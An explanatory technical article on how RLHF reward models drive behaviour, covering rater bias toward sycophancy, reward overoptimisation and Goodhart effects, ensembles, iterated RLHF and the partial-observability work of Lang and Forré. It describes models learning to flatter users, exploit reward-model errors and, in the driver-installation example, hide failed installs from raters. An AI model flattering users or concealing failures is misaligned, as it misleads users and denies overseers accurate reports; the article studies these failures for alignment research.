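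If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly, each of these log-odds is a difference between two scores. Averaging them gives the difference between the average scores, so $B$ equals the reward gap.

A small bias in raters' choices is enough to change a policy substantially. The gap of 0.3 on the muscle question means that raters choose the agreeing answer 57% of the time, but training at $\beta=10$ raises the policy's rate of agreement from 30% to 90%. Similarly, the confident but wrong answer from an earlier section won 62% of its comparisons, and a policy that began by giving it half the time would give it 88% of the time at $\beta=4$.

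Because $B$ averages log-odds, it can give a different result from a simple count of wins. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10%, which are perhaps openly grovelling, win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of the comparisons overall, yet $B$ is about −0.09, because a 1% win rate has log-odds of −4.6. Very light training would therefore reduce agreement, but training with $\beta$ above about 0.1 would increase it, because training quickly removes the grovelling answers and leaves the ones that raters like.

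The link between $B$ and the reward gap can also break if no set of scores fits the raters' choices. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which $B$ is 0.32, but the fitted scores favour corrections by 0.07. They prove a limit on how far this can go. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error in the model's predicted choice shares for these mixed pairs, and suppose all the true and predicted shares lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. The gap is then at least

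$$B-\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

If the shares lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, the correction is 0.22, so a $B$ of 0.3 still guarantees that the reward favours agreement. An average error of three points would make the correction too large for that guarantee.

As described earlier, raters tend to favour answers that match a user's views. Which answer they favour depends on what the user believes, so including prompts from both sides of a debate won't cancel the bias. A model trained on such data could tell users on both sides that they are right.

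The bias may arise because raters share the user's misconception and choose the answer they already believe. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but didn't test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. This matters for companies that train on users' own ratings, a practice that played a part in OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering version of GPT-4o (discussed later).

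### How often does the reward favour agreement?

To find out how common these gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from an existing test of sycophancy. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"). In others, the user challenged the model's first reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 answers, telling the model to support the user in half of them and to put accuracy first in the other half. They scored the answers with three public reward models, which were trained on human comparisons and ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

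On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models, so the largest was no better than the smallest. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged the first reply.

The reward favoured correction on most prompts, but overall agreement could still rise if the gaps in favour of agreement were larger, or if they occurred on prompts where the base policy was less certain. The researchers also acknowledge a confound. The two instructions probably changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and the study didn't control for length or warmth, so some of the gap may reflect a general preference for encouraging answers.

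They then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They split the prompts by which kind of answer had the higher average score, and ran best-of-N with a different language model that was not instructed to agree or correct. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favoured it and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. They used the same reward model to measure the gap and to choose the answers, which makes the result less surprising. But it does show that a gap measured on answers one model was instructed to write carries over to answers another model gives without those instructions.

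There is less evidence from actual training. The PPO-trained version of the second model agreed with users more often than the version before it, but this is only one pair of models. Reinforcement learning also changed the model on all prompts together, so the comparison can't show whether the measured gaps caused the increase in agreement.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If the reward favours agreement by a known amount, an obvious remedy is to subtract that amount. Shapira and colleagues looked for the policy that agrees no more often than the base policy but otherwise stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the one that ordinary training would produce. There is exactly one such policy. Developers would get it by subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief, where

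$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{M_{\text{agree}}}{M_{\text{correct}}}\right\}$$

and each $M$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over base answers of that kind.

On the muscle question, the right penalty is 0.3 at every level of pressure. It makes the two kinds of answer score the same and keeps agreement at 30%. On the Great Wall question, the right penalty is zero at $\beta=1$, because training lowers agreement without one. At $\beta=2$ it is 0.61.

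In the Great Wall example, the penalty lowers the score of all agreeing answers equally, so it limits how often the model agrees but doesn't change the mix of agreeing answers. At $\beta=2$, agreement would be back at 30%, but four fifths of the agreeing answers would contain the invented quotation. That is about 24% of all answers, compared with 0.3% before training.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts, which keeps the rate of agreement unchanged only on average. Applying either penalty requires knowing when the user is wrong and whether an answer agrees with them. Agreement can be subtle, such as leaving out a counterargument, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

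They didn't test the penalty themselves, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried something similar in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activations, then subtracted the probe's output from the reward. They asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems, sometimes telling it that the user liked or disliked the poem. When they chose the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers (best-of-N sampling), the original reward made the feedback depend more on the user's opinion, and the corrected reward made it depend less. This is good evidence that a penalty can reverse the drift, although choosing among 32 answers applies only mild pressure. A policy under long training would have more opportunity to find the probe's mistakes.

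### What does a reward model pay for?

Agreement is only one behaviour, and a developer may want to see everything a reward model favours. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, propose a measure they call feature imprint. They had GPT-4 Turbo label every text in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 160,800 pairs, for 19 features such as harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence. They then fitted the regression

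$$r(x,y)=\alpha_x+\sum_f b_f\,f(x,y)+\text{error},$$

where $f(x,y)$ is 1 if the text has feature $f$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_x$ absorbs whatever is specific to the prompt. The imprint $b_f$ is the number of points the reward model adds for that feature when the other labelled features stay the same.

The researchers compared two versions of an open reward model, one trained without the HH-RLHF labels and one trained with them. With the labels, the harmlessness imprint rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and the eloquence imprint fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The labels therefore made the reward model favor harmless answers, as intended, but it still rewarded polished writing. At $\beta=1$, a bonus of 2.09 would multiply the odds of a harmless answer over an otherwise identical harmful one by about eight.

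The later version still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs, including 8% that the earlier version had got right. Many of these pairs may have doubtful labels, since GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs. On pairs that both versions got wrong, it agreed with the human rater only 34% of the time. That doesn't prove the humans were mistaken, because the two kinds of model could make the same mistakes. Revel and colleagues also warn that different language models sometimes assign different feature labels.

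An imprint comes closer to measuring a cause than a plain difference in averages does, but it adjusts only for features that someone thought to label. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) goes further by having a language model rewrite an answer to change one feature, then rewrite the result to change it back. It compares the scores of the two rewrites instead of using the original, which may contain typos that any rewriting would fix. In one test, the researchers added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. A comparison of averages suggested that the reward model penalized opening vowels, while the double rewrite correctly found almost no effect. Applied to leading reward models, the method suggested that much of their apparent preference for length came from other features of long answers.

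For predicting drift, however, the plain difference in averages is the right quantity, as long as it comes from the base policy's own answers. Suppose a reward model rewards only good formatting, and the base policy formats its agreeing answers better than its corrections. A double rewrite would correctly show that agreement has no effect on the score. Training would still increase agreement, because selecting for formatting also selects the answers that agree. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports that during best-of-N sampling, reward models gave higher average scores to answers with a feature they didn't favour in matched pairs.

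The causal estimate matters when developers want to fix the problem. In the formatting example, they could improve the layout of corrections instead of penalising agreement. Reber and colleagues say it isn't clear how their estimates translate into the behaviour of a trained model. This may be because, under the covariance rule, that behaviour also depends on which features occur together in the base policy's answers.

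### What the prediction needs

Someone has to name a behaviour before the rule can be applied to it. A developer who measures only agreement and length will get no warning about invented quotations. Methods that search for features automatically can help. Movva and colleagues applied one to preference data. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for 50 pairs of scored answers and found six candidate biases. *UNMASK* (2026) recovered several known biases, including ones for length and formatting, without instructions to look for them. That is reassuring, but it can't show how many unknown biases such a search would miss.

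The behaviour must also be measurable in a single answer, which is easier for bullet points than for manipulation of the reader. If the classifier's mistakes are correlated with the score, for example because it misses agreement that is elegantly phrased, the estimated covariance can have the wrong sign.

Finally, the behaviour has to be common enough in the base policy's answers to appear in a sample. If a behaviour occurs once in a million answers and scores 3 points more than everything else, a few thousand samples will almost certainly miss it, but at $\beta=5$ it would make up about 77% of the trained policy's answers. Training can't produce an answer whose base probability is exactly zero, but a language model gives almost all text a nonzero probability, so the practical problem is behaviours that are too rare to show up in the sample.

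### How close is real training to the formula?

The calculations above assume that training reaches the ideal solution separately on every prompt. In practice, a network that learns to agree with users on prompts where agreement is rewarded can also start agreeing on prompts where correcting them would get a higher reward. A developer could therefore work out correctly which response the reward favours on each prompt and still mispredict how the trained model behaves.

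The training algorithm also matters. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and its variants are now standard in training language models. GRPO draws a group of answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. The original version also divides each answer's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

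Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, showed that this process settles at a different point from the one the exponential formula gives. With groups of two, the result depends only on the order of the scores. With large groups, the size of a gap matters only relative to the spread of scores on that prompt. If we apply their analysis to the muscle question with large groups and a penalty weight of 1, agreement settles at about 74% instead of 37%. This would be true even if agreeing answers scored only 0.003 more than corrections, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small gaps.

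The direction of the change is more robust than its size. Vojnovic and Yun's result implies that, for large groups and light optimization pressure, the change on a single prompt is still proportional to the covariance, but divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Over many prompts, even the direction can differ from standard RLHF, because prompts with small score gaps count for more. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO would follow the exponential formula again if it dropped the division by the standard deviation and used the ordinary KL divergence as the penalty.

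The value of $\beta$ in a training script can mislead too. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examined four common ways of estimating the KL penalty and adding it to training. Only one, which subtracts the penalty from the reward as early RLHF did, pushed the policy in the correct direction on average. Another had no restraining effect on average, whatever its weight, and a third made training collapse. The version used in GRPO trained stably but didn't optimise the intended objective. The experiments used automatically checked mathematics problems, but the errors come from how the code handles the penalty, so they would also arise with a learned reward.

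A developer therefore can't expect to get the right percentage by putting the $\beta$ from the settings into the formula. It is safer to use the covariance only to predict the direction of change early in training, then sample the policy at regular intervals to measure how often it agrees and which of its answers now score highest.

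## What happens when a model is trained too hard against the reward?

Heavy training can make rare answers common, as with the invented astronaut quotation. Training against a reward model can therefore ruin the policy even if the model scores the base policy's answers quite accurately. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt. An answer's true quality is the chance that it is acceptable. The proxy reward, the score used in training, gives 60% weight to true quality and 40% to a spurious feature that happened to go with good answers in the labels.

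| Answer | Base probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The correlation between proxy reward and quality is 0.88 over the base policy's answers, so a developer who checked the reward model on a sample would probably be pleased with it. Best-of-N returns the hack if any of the N draws is the hack, which happens with probability $1-0.98^N$. It returns the fair answer only if every draw is fair, with probability $0.49^N$, and otherwise it returns the good one.

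| Draws N | Good | Fair | Hack | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 72% | 24% | 4% | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 72% | 0% | 28% | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 13% | 0% | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Up to four draws, best-of-N mostly replaces fair answers with good ones. After that, hardly any fair answers are left, and the proxy reward can rise only by replacing good answers with hacks. Each of these replacements raises the reward by 0.02 and lowers quality by 0.5. From 19 draws on, the result is worse than the base policy, although the proxy reward is still rising.

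Gans wrote the example for training with a drift penalty, where quality declines later than it does under best-of-N. Quality peaks at 0.86 when the optimisation pressure β is about 28, and falls below its starting level only when β reaches about 120. The decline comes later because training, unlike best-of-N, responds to the size of the gap between scores, and the hack scores only slightly higher than the good answer. If the hack scored 0.84 instead of 0.64, quality would fall below its starting level at a β of about 10.

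Errors grow quickly because the trained policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{\beta r}$, before rescaling. If the proxy reward $r$ is the true reward $r^*$ plus an error, this multiplier splits into two parts, $e^{\beta r}=e^{\beta r^*}\times e^{\beta\,\text{error}}$. Overrating an answer by one point therefore multiplies its probability, before rescaling, by an extra factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 4. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that the shortfall from training on the proxy instead of the true reward can grow exponentially with both the error and β.

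### Measuring the rise and fall

Overoptimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Measuring it with people would take an enormous number of human judgements, because researchers need to know the policy's true quality at many levels of optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with another reward model. This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project, compared pairs of answers and always chose the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these choices, optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked the gold score.

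The gold score typically rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With $d=\sqrt{K}$, the square root of the drift from the base policy, two formulas fitted the change in gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(u-v\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(u-v\log d).$$

The fitted number $u$ sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and $v$ sets how quickly errors reduce the gain. Under the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at $d=u/2v$ and the gain is gone at $d=u/v$. Since drift is $d^2$, that is four times the drift at the peak. With reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about seven times the drift at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

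Larger reward models did better, and $v$ fell smoothly as they grew. More labels also helped, though the trend was less smooth. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many labels made a difference, but going over the same labels four times did not. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same drift. This comparison covered only two policy sizes. Gao and colleagues also warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically, and that the trends could fail to hold for policies that can.

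The penalty for drift made training settle closer to the base policy, much as stopping early would have, but surprisingly it didn't raise the gold score at any given drift. Gao and colleagues suspect that this result is sensitive to the training settings. Reinforcement learning also drifted much further than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a developer can't find a safe value of $K$ with best-of-N and use it as the limit for PPO. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found a similar difference on safety and summarisation tasks, where best-of-N came close to the highest reward theoretically possible for its drift, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short.

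Why does the gold score fall, instead of just levelling off? Random error in the proxy isn't enough to explain it. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, both following bell curves. Choosing answers with high proxy scores then means partly choosing lucky ones, and an answer that scores $z$ above average on the proxy has an expected gold score of

$$z\times\frac{\text{variance of gold reward}}{\text{variance of gold reward}+\text{variance of noise}}$$

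above average. If the noise has a third of the gold reward's variance, three quarters of every gain is real. Progress is slower than it looks, but it never reverses. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the reversal to answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the network may learn that longer is always better and apply this at lengths where extra text adds nothing.

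Experiments of this kind are seriously limited because the gold reward model is itself learned. They measure how far a policy falls short by a large network's standard, which may differ from what is good for people. If raters liked a confident tone, the gold model may have learned to reward it too, and a policy that becomes more confident and less accurate could improve on both scores. Real quality could then peak well before the gold score does. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't capture a mismatch between the labels and what people really want. All the language-model experiments on overoptimisation in the rest of this section have the same limit when they rely on a gold model.

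### How much training can the labels support?

Gao and colleagues found no tidy formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the gold rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With $M$ comparisons and a drift of at most $K$, the average gain in gold reward can't exceed

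$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain therefore grows as the square root of $K$ or of $\log M$, whichever is smaller.

$K$ limits the gain even if the reward model is perfect. The best of $N$ draws from a bell curve is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average when $N$ is large, and best-of-N drifts by a little less than $\log N$. A drift of $K$ therefore gives a gain of about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, and Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy with the same drift can gain more. Gao and colleagues saw the same square-root growth before the gold score began to fall.

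The limit set by $M$ applies however far the policy drifts. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. In this model, the comparisons provide no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the average. A policy can do no better than give the best of the compared answers that suit the prompt. There are about $2pM$ of those, and the best of that many draws gives the second half of the bound. Fitting the reward model more cleverly wouldn't help, because the labels don't contain the missing information.

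Comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, or 774 answers for 300,000 comparisons, can bring the gain fairly close to the bound. If the labels are noiseless, they give a complete ranking of these answers, and the policy can choose the highest-ranked one that suits the prompt. When the dataset is large and the drift limit is generous, the gain is smaller than the bound by a factor of only about $\sqrt2$. With noisy labels, the gain grows in the same pattern, but the pattern takes more comparisons to appear.

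Under this law, the ceiling rises very slowly as labels are added. If every compared answer were relevant to the prompt ($p=1$), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the ceiling by 37%, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Doubling its level at 1,000 comparisons would take about eight trillion comparisons.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from LMArena, and the gold model labelled 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Then, on 128 new prompts, they used each proxy to choose among $N$ answers, with $N$ up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward it reached at any $N$. For the smallest proxy, the table gives the share of the variation in these peaks that different formulas explain.

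| Peak gain grows in line with | Noiseless labels | About a third of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| $\log M$ | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 80.3% | 77.5% |
| $M$ | 57.1% | 53.7% |

The data clearly favour logarithmic growth, but for this proxy they don't distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. For the two larger proxies, the square root predicted the results significantly more accurately when the labels were noiseless. The gold rewards didn't follow a bell curve exactly, so the pattern seems to hold even when the theory's assumptions aren't fully met. But the experiment mainly tested the limit set by $M$, since the researchers chose the best $N$ each time. They also increased $M$ by adding prompts, so the amount of data and its variety grew together. They didn't train a policy, but imitated training by reweighting the existing answers by $e^{\beta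 r}$, which gave much the same results as best-of-N.

The practical advice for developers is to let the drift $K$ grow in line with $\log(pM)$, since less drift forgoes possible improvement and more risks overoptimisation. With ten times as many comparisons, a developer could allow about 2.3 more drift, which for best-of-N means roughly ten times as many draws. The rule is less useful for setting the initial limit, because nobody knows $p$ for a real collection of prompts. If $p$ is 1%, 300,000 comparisons would justify a drift of about 8, but if $p$ is 0.01%, they would justify only about 3.4.

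The theorem also doesn't imply that quality will fall beyond this point. If the proxy gave every answer its correct expected reward given the labels, extra drift would neither help nor harm, because answers that nobody had compared would get only an average score. A real network extrapolates and may give some of those answers very high scores.

### Can a limit on drift fail completely?

Limiting drift makes sense if a model must drift far to reach a very high reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this depends on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is light-tailed if values above $t$ become rarer at least exponentially as $t$ grows, as in a bell curve, and heavy-tailed if they become rarer more slowly.

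Suppose the base policy's chance of giving an answer that scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$, which is a heavy tail. Answers scoring above 1,000 then turn up once in a billion tries. A new policy that gives them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base policy, raises the average reward by at least 10 with a drift of only 0.15. A policy that instead gives answers scoring above 100,000 once in 10,000 tries also raises the average by at least 10, but its drift is only 0.0024. With a light tail of $e^{-t}$, either change would produce a drift of about 10.

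If the extreme scores are errors, the policy's average reward has risen enormously while at least 99% of its answers are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that when errors have heavy tails and true quality doesn't, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward with almost no drift and almost no gain in quality. Training won't necessarily find such a policy. They think the risk is greater when developers hold the drift at a fixed target, because the policy can then increase its reward by letting its ordinary answers get worse and using the drift this frees up for more extreme hacks.

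If the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, training harder leads to ever higher quality. Independence is essential, and it isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of quality. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy scores every answer correctly except those within one standard deviation of the average, where it makes random errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. An answer that scores 8 is then far more likely to be a middling one with a large positive error than one that is truly eight standard deviations above average. As the required score rises, the average quality of the answers that reach it falls back to that of the base policy.

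Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts from a chat model, the larger one's scores looked close to a bell curve. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. An automated search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model was very unlikely to produce it. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 and cause a drift of 13, so a limit on drift works well against gibberish like this.

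So the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured probably has a different cause. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors and quality are related, and that the features that fool a reward model also make answers worse. This is close to Gao and colleagues' explanation. But two reward models are a small sample, a search can miss rare strings, and the tails of the scores are only indirect evidence about the tails of the errors. A developer could rule out catastrophic Goodhart by capping the reward. The cap is harmless if nothing is truly worth more than the cap, but a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

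### Using several reward models

A hack that exploits one reward model's mistake may not work on another. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same labels from different random starting points and combined their scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance among the five scores. The last two methods are pessimistic because they lower an answer's score when the reward models disagree about it.

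If one reward model gives the hack from the first example a score of 1.00 and another gives it 0.44, while both give the good answer 0.62, the hack still wins on average score, with 0.72. It loses under the lowest-score rule because its lowest score is 0.44.

Coste and colleagues used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters and, in some experiments, flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 draws, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than those of single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. Neither pessimistic method showed any overoptimisation, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. Under PPO, pessimism alone reduced overoptimisation but did not prevent it. Adding a light drift penalty with a weight of 0.01 (β = 100) prevented it with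 almost no loss of quality, whereas a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 (β = 5), which limited the policy considerably.

These are large gains for a simple method, but they depend on the reward models making different mistakes. If both had scored the hack 1.00, pessimism would have changed nothing. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found several hacks that survived for this reason. Ensembles of reward models that were pretrained separately worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but even the separately pretrained models shared some errors. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that a growing ensemble approaches the true reward if its members' errors average out, but that any error they share remains. A bias in the labels is one example, because every network trained on those labels can learn it. Ensembles also take more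 memory and computing power, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes estimating the uncertainty from a single reward model instead.

### Does DPO avoid the problem?

DPO still overoptimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. With all three methods, quality declined in a consistent way as the policies drifted further from the starting model. The researchers lacked the resources to test larger models.

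The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on how the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers change relative to each other. Suppose each starts at 20%, and training lowers the chosen answer to 10% and the rejected one to 1%. The loss improves because the chosen answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one. But 29% of the probability has moved to answers outside the pair, and the pair's label is no evidence that those answers are good.

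### Fresh labels

Developers can also pause training partway, collect comparisons of the current policy's answers, and train a new reward model before continuing. In the first example, 87% of the answers after best-of-100 are hacks. Many of the new pairs would therefore contain a hack and a good answer, and raters who preferred the good answer would supply the missing labels.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal part of the distance $d$, and $u$ and $v$ stay the same, the final gold score is

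$$R=d\,(u-v\log d+v\log k).$$

A second round adds $0.69\,vd$, while a fourth adds only $0.29\,vd$. Fresh labels offset some of the decline, but they don't improve $u$, which includes the loss from ordinary noise in the reward model.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter policy, using a gold reward model to label answers to 1,000 prompts per round. The reward models became harder to exploit, and gold scores rose. For most versions of the method, the gains shrank after the third round, and every version still showed a little overoptimisation after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked far better than the alternatives. One plausible reason is that a reward model trained only on the latest answers could again give high scores to hacks that raters had rejected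 in earlier rounds.

Each round's starting policy also mattered. Restarting from the base policy each time was reliable but limited how far training could go. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, even with a better reward model.

In these experiments, the gold model could score any new answer by the same standard. Real labellers may miss what is wrong with a new hack, and then the next round will reward it again. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that over repeated rounds, a policy and its evaluator can settle into shared blind spots instead of removing them.

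## What happens when raters cannot see or check what the model did?

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite an early robotics case in which raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it looked like a grasp on video, so the raters approved and the training rewarded the wrong movement. Closer attention would not have helped much, because the video didn't show whether the hand was holding the ball.

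People who rate language models are now in the same position. An assistant may read web pages, run commands and edit files, then show the user a short message about the result, and the user can still click thumbs up or thumbs down.

### A rater who fills in the gaps

Lang and colleagues model a rater who sees only part of an episode and guesses the rest. Write $o$ for what the rater sees and $q(e \mid o)$ for the probability they then give to episode $e$. The rater values what they see at its expected value and chooses by the usual formula:

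$$v(o)=\sum_e q(e\mid o)\,G(e),\qquad P(o_1\succ o_2)=\sigma\big(a\,[v(o_1)-v(o_2)]\big).$$

Standard RLHF does not model the rater's guess about the parts of the episode they can't see. It treats each choice as a judgement of the episode itself, so it learns $v$, how good the episode looks to the rater, instead of $G$, how good it is.

Suppose an agent has to install a driver. Leaving the system untouched is worth 0, a failed installation with the error shown is worth −1, and a failed installation with the error hidden is worth −2, because the owner doesn't know that anything is broken. The agent can hide the error by adding one option to the command, and the screen then looks the same as if it had done nothing.

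A rater who sees a clean screen thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure, so they value the screen at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−2) = −0.4. They value an honest error message at −1, so at a sharpness of 1 they prefer the clean screen 65% of the time. If the policy initially hid half its failures, training at $\beta=4$ would make it hide 92% of them.

The rater favours the honest error message only if their suspicion is above 50%. More generally, if the rater deducts $c$ for a failure and a further $h$ for hiding it, their suspicion has to exceed $c/(c+h)$. A rater who hates concealment ($h=9$, with $c=1$) needs only just over 10% suspicion, while one who doesn't mind it ($h=0$) will never favour the error message. In simulations of a similar installation task, Lang and colleagues found that the trained agent switched from hiding failures to reporting them exactly where their version of this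 formula predicts.

The rater's 20% suspicion in this example could have been accurate when the labels were collected, then become far too low once training had made hidden failures common. Lang and colleagues point out that a perfect reasoner who always knew the current policy would judge it correctly on average, so this incentive would disappear. But a reward model reflects the beliefs raters had when they labelled its data. New labels help only if raters have since become more suspicious, and they have no reason to be if the output they see shows no sign of failure.

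### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Now suppose a successful installation is worth 3 and always shows up on the screen. The agent can leave the system alone, try the installation and show any error, or try it and hide any error.

| Chance of success | Policy | True value | How it looks at 20% suspicion | How it looks at 80% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Leave alone | 0 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
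| 50% | Try, show errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | Try, hide errors | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 10% | Leave alone | 0 | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| 10% | Try, show errors | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 10% | Try, hide errors | −1.5 | −0.06 | −1.14 |

When the chance of success is 50% and the rater is trusting, hiding errors looks best to the rater, although showing them is worth twice as much. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if raters overestimate its episodes by more, on average, than they overestimate the best policy's, and it also looks better to them overall. Here the average overestimate is 0 for the best policy and 0.8 for the policy that hides errors. The definition is about the rater's false beliefs and doesn't require any intent from the model.

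When an installation has a 10% chance of success and the rater is suspicious, the policy that looks best is to attempt it and show the error if it fails, because doing nothing would look like a cover-up. This is overjustification, in which raters underestimate the policy less than they would the best policy, but its true value is lower. Here the average underestimate is 0, compared with 1.6 for the best policy, and the true value is −0.6, compared with 0. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

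When an attempt has a 10% chance of success, the best policy is to leave the system alone, but that policy never looks best to raters, however strongly they suspect hidden errors. If the model tries and hides any errors, raters see the same clean screen as if it had done nothing nine times in ten and a success the other time, so trying always looks better.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two problems must appear whenever the policy that looks best isn't truly best, and the truly best policy isn't among those that look best. The proof is short. Let $J$ be a policy's average true value, $J_{\text{look}}$ its average value as raters see it, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ the average over- and underestimates. Then

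$$J_{\text{look}}=J+E^+-E^-.$$

Replacing the best policy with the best-looking one raises $J_{\text{look}}$ and lowers $J$, so $E^+-E^-$ must rise. This means that $E^+$ rises, which is deceptive inflation, or $E^-$ falls, which is overjustification, or both.

The theorem assumes that an episode always looks the same to the rater, that choices follow the formula above, and that training has unlimited labels and finds the policy with the highest learned reward. The result also applies to DPO, which learns from the same choices. A drift penalty would weaken it. The theorem mainly classifies the possible failures into two kinds, and it doesn't establish how often they occur or how serious they are.

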